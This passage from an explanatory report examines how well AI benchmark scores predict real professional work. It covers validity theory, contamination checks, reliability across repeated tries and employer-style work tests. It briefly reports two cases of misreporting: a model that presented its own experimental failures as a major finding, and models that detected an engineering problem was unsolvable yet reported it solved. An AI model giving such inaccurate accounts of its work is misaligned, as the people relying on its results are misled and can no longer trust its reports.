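A combined ranking also leaves developers less room to choose a flattering result. With 38 banking areas, many companies could find one in which their model ranks first. A company choosing one assistant for all its staff also needs some way to combine the domains.

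The strongest statistical argument for combining domain scores is that a score based on many items is more precise than one based on a few. Suppose models' true strengths in law, relative to their general level, have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a short law test has a standard error of 5 points. If both are roughly normal and the general level is well measured, the best estimate of a model's true relative strength in law is only 3²/(3² + 5²), or 26%, of the measured difference between its law score and its general level. A model that scores 10 points above its general level in law is probably only about 2.6 points better there. With four times as many law items, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the estimate rises to 59% of the measured difference. A law firm with only a short law test should therefore rely mostly on the overall score, and give the law result more weight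 if the test is longer.

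## Does a benchmark score show how well a model will do real work?

A benchmark score shows how well a model did on one set of tasks under test conditions. It predicts performance on real work only if that work makes similar demands, and most benchmark builders don't check whether it does. The few direct comparisons suggest that scores distinguish strong models from weak ones but are a poor guide for choosing between two strong ones.

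### From an exam score to "good at medicine"

If a model answers 90% of the questions on a medical exam correctly, its developer must make several assumptions to conclude that it is good at medicine. Any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The answer key is right | The model loses marks for correct answers |
| The score is stable | A second run or a reworded question gives a different result |
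| The questions are new to the model | It saw them, or their answers, in training |
| The questions test medicine and little else | The model knows the answer but gets the required format wrong |
| The questions cover the field | The exam leaves out follow-up care or whole specialties |
| Clinical work makes similar demands | Patients leave out facts that an exam question would supply |
| Clinicians use the answers well | They ignore good advice or accept bad advice |

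A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 99 of its physics questions that need several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the reference answer was wrong or made no physical sense, so a physicist who answered every question correctly would probably score about 84%.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together let a score predict results on new questions of the same kind. The model must not have trained on the test items, the items must be independent random draws from one population of questions, and there must be enough of them. A medical exam could meet all three and still reveal little about clinical work, because its items are drawn from a population of exam questions. Predicting how well a model will do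 with patients requires separate evidence.

### Two accounts of validity

Philosophers disagree about what evidence makes a test valid. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a test is valid if its scores relate to other measures as theory predicts. A theory of medical ability might predict that exam scores correlate strongly with skill at reading case notes, less strongly with general reasoning and weakly with writing poetry. If the exam correlates as strongly with a law test as with reading case notes, it may be measuring general ability rather than medical ability.

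Zhu applied this kind of check to four benchmarks of paid work or tool use, including GDPval. Scores on these benchmarks correlated with scores on academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, the builders of the four benchmarks have not yet shown that they measure something different from what academic tests measure.

The other account comes from the educational researchers Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. They held that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores, so the same exam can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka turn this into a four-step procedure for benchmarks. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters could follow it like this:

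1. State the conclusion it wants to draw, such as "this model's letters will need few corrections".
2. List what would have to be true, for example that the test cases resemble the hospital's patients.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, perhaps to routine surgical cases, and check it again.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers the first account for research on broad abilities. He argues that researchers can't judge whether a score supports a claim about reasoning until they have defined "reasoning" by its relations to memory, knowledge and other abilities. He rejects a third account, which requires an ability to exist inside the model and cause its scores, because nobody has found an internal mechanism for anything as broad as reasoning.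 Messick and Kane's account suits a buyer better, because the hospital can test discharge letters without deciding what medical ability is.

### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues measured how often benchmark builders supply evidence of either kind. They started with 46,114 conference articles from 2018 to 2024 and narrowed them to 522 using a keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept 445 for the review.

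| What the articles do | Share |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with other benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compare models with people | 32.4% |
| Compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% figure is on the high side because it includes articles whose authors only suggest that their design reflects what users want. Definitions are also of limited help, because nearly half of those given (47.8%) are for terms with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness".

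The percentages are approximate. Two experts each coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 after correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample also predates most of today's agent benchmarks, which tend to use more realistic tasks.

Borrowing exam questions can unintentionally distort a benchmark. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score doesn't show that a model can calculate correctly with the awkward numbers that come up in real work.

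### Estimating the ability behind the scores

Kearns compares three statistical methods for estimating mathematical ability from many benchmarks that are all meant to measure it. The methods use all the scores together because no single benchmark is fully reliable.

A factor model explains benchmark scores as the result of a few hidden abilities and measurement error. It doesn't account for parameter count, so its main "ability" mostly reflects the language model's size. An observational scaling law reduces the scores to a few components and uses them to predict results on other tasks. It doesn't account for measurement error, so the components also reflect quirks of the particular benchmarks.

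Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. It assumes that size influences abilities and that abilities influence scores, which also include measurement error. It can then rate a small language model as good at logic if that model is unusually good at logic for its size, whereas a factor model might mostly measure how small it is.

He fitted all three to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structured model beat the factor model on measures of fit that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that tracked size disappeared. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling law did.

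The method makes progress in separating ability from size, but the held-out tasks were also benchmark tasks, so the result doesn't show that the estimated abilities predict anything outside testing. Combining many benchmarks cancels only the faults that differ between them, so if every medical benchmark is a written exam, the estimated ability will be the ability to pass written exams. The method also needs parameter counts, so it can't be applied to most leading models.

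### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A more direct approach is to give models real assignments and grade the results as an employer would. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

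*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models' work using rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric items, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was studying. A model can rarely make this kind of mistake on an exam question, because someone else has already designed the experiment.

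The two leaders were also close on Epoch AI's general index, where Fable 5.1 scored 166 and Astra 169, so the index and the work test agreed in October. They disagreed in November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, with people grading the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

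Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, so it is several points above GPT-6 Astra, yet both Astra models averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks. If the two rounds used comparable tasks, OpenAI's newer model improved on benchmarks without getting better at that work.

A set of 11 tasks is small for a conclusion like that. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the margin of error for the average gap is about 17 points, the same size as the November result. The tasks also all come from one research organisation, Epoch AI. It dropped a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average understates how much of the office's work AI can do.

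### Other tests of work give other orders

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including 3D design, video, audio and web applications. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of results judged at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's launch, eight months earlier, scored 2.5%. Some of the improvement comes from better software around the newer models.

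Fable 5 completed about 38 projects and Opus 4.8 about 20, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. On the original GDPval, though, Mercor lists Opus 4.8 ahead, with 84.5% to Fable 5's 78.6%. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, even though both use professionals' assignments and compare models with paid experts. They also give very different impressions of how much work Fable 5 can do.

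Which model was best in November 2026 also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, despite its weakness in software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch AI's tasks involve more writing and graphics, so each ranking may be accurate for the kind of work it covers.

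All of these tests have a model working alone, while most professionals use models as assistants. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, describes a pilot that tried to measure this assistance directly. The pilot randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

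An employer can use that number more easily than a benchmark score, because it measures people's time. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that Fable 5 simply had the better programmers. But the pilot covers only one task, whose result is unusually easy to measure. It also compares only two models, and showing how benchmark gaps translate into time saved would take several models with known scores. In medicine, an equivalent study would randomly assign clinicians to models with different exam scores and compare the clinicians' errors on the same cases.

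### Why scores fall on new questions

Contamination can make a benchmark score a worse guide to real work, since a memorised answer doesn't help with a new problem. Mercor tests for this by having experts write new tasks for public benchmarks. One of these benchmarks is BrowseComp, where a model has to keep searching the web for information that is hard to find. The first two columns show results from late September 2026.

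| Model | Original | Extended | Expected if all new tasks were equally harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% | 61% |
| Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.3% | 47.2% | 48% |

GPT-6 Sol leads Sonnet 5.5 by 2.8 points on the original benchmark but trails it by 9.8 points on the extended version. This reversal could mean that GPT-6 Sol had seen the public questions, or only that the new tasks are harder.

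The last column tests that explanation by assuming that the new tasks are harder by the same amount for every model, which would divide each model's odds of a right answer by the same factor. The factor used is 5.5, chosen to fit the four models other than GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol's odds on the original are 89.4 to 10.6, or 8.4, and dividing them by 5.5 gives 1.5, which is a success rate of 61%. For each of the other four models, the same calculation comes within about 4 points of the actual score. Greater difficulty can therefore explain those four falls, even though they range from 26 to 38 points.

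Sonnet 5.5 is the exception, scoring 19 points higher than expected. It may have gained less than the others from exposure to the public questions, or it may be unusually good at the new ones. Opus 5.5, from the same developer, fell about as far as expected, so differences between companies' training data don't obviously explain the result. Mercor wrote only 100 new tasks, so the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol has a margin of error of 10 points or more.

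Several checks could separate contamination from difficulty:

- Test models whose training ended before the public questions appeared. If they fall as far as newer models, the new tasks are harder. This works only if the older models can solve a reasonable share of the originals.
- Have people attempt both sets. A human score that stays level would point to contamination.
- Reword the public questions without changing what they ask, as Xiao and Cheng did, which keeps the difficulty about the same.
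- Block web pages that contain the questions. In a search test, a model might find a leaked answer during the test itself.
- Look at items with a wrong answer key. A model that reproduces an unusual wrong answer has probably seen it.

The extended version of GDPval changes the order even more. Of the five models Mercor lists at the top, Fable 5 was the lowest on the original but now comes first, with 65.3%. Grok 4.6 drops from first to third, with 61.8%. The rank correlation between the two versions for these five models is −0.2. Because they were selected by their extended scores, which favours models that moved up, the correlation across all models is probably higher. Still, Fable 5 now beats Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points, and it also ranks above Opus 4.8 in the Remote Labor Index. This single pair is some evidence that the new tasks predict freelance work better than the old ones. However, Mercor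 sells expert-written tasks, so it benefits commercially if public tests look unreliable.

### Training for the test

New questions can reveal that a model has memorised answers, but they are less good at revealing that it has practised on similar tasks. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its items. The model will then do well on new questions in the same style, but may do much worse on work that looks different. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the SAT and give it as one reason benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic effects.

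The experiments described earlier show how narrow such gains can be. In the BenchHub experiment, a small model trained on one mathematics test did far worse on a mix of nine. Some of the gains Yang and colleagues measured may reflect only practice in stating answers properly.

Practising for a benchmark can also make a model better at the real work. A model that trains on realistic tax returns may become better at tax, as a trainee accountant would. One way to check is to compare its gain on the target benchmark with its gain on a second test of the same job that uses a different format, graders and source material. If the training adds 20 points on the first test, a gain of 15 on the second would mean that most of the improvement carries over, while a gain of 2 would suggest that the model had mainly learned the benchmark.

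### Right once or right every time

An average score doesn't show whether a model is reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

How much a model's score drops when it must answer each question correctly several times in a row depends on how its errors are distributed. A model that always fails the same 3% of questions still scores 97%. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing each question on every attempt, it will answer only about 86% of the questions correctly five times in a row. Users can learn to avoid the questions a model always fails, but random failures force them to check everything. Random failures also add up over a long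 job, so a job with 20 steps that each succeed 97% of the time succeeds only 54% of the time.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, so the drop may be smaller for text-only work. The result was milder in a small software test by Kryukov and Petrov (2026), which ran models three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building web applications. Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were predictable because they were on the one task it never solved. The other two were on one or two tasks, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks (86–90%) on all three runs.

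### A professional label on an exam

Domain benchmarks have all of these problems. A test labelled "law" or "engineering" has questions about that subject, but a lawyer or engineer also has to work out what the question is, notice missing information and recognise when a request can't be met.

*EnigmaForge* (2026) tests some of these skills separately. Models read a story, recover its facts and take the action the situation requires. In one version the prompt states the problem, and in another the model has to notice it. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second at recovering facts, with a score of 0.919 out of 1, but ranked 14th at acting on unstated problems, taking the right action in only 22.0% of them. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on unstated problems, with 80.1%, and did equally well when the prompt stated the problem. Most benchmarks always state the problem, so these two models could score the same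 on a professional exam.

Engineering has a similar gap between standard problems and less familiar ones. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard problems. On 25 problems that span more than one physical regime, scores ranged from 0 to 25, and many wrong answers came from applying textbook shortcuts where they don't hold. Models could also detect that a problem had no solution and still report it as solved. A test with only solvable problems would miss this error, which could cause an accident in real engineering work.

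Realistic materials only partly close the gap between a benchmark and real work. Professionals wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents and placed them among irrelevant files, as in a real office. But Epoch AI notes that about 90% of the tasks require a text response and that the builders used language models to make tasks harder. It is unclear how closely the tasks still resemble ordinary work in a bank or law firm.

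Some evidence suggests that benchmarks predict performance better when they match the work more closely. Zhu describes a study by Wan and colleagues, who built tests for particular occupations and compared them with general benchmarks as predictors of GDPval scores. Across ten models, the occupational tests predicted those scores at least as well as the general benchmarks in most comparisons. But GDPval is itself a benchmark, so the study shows that one test of professional tasks can predict another, not whether either predicts how well a model will work in an office or a clinic.
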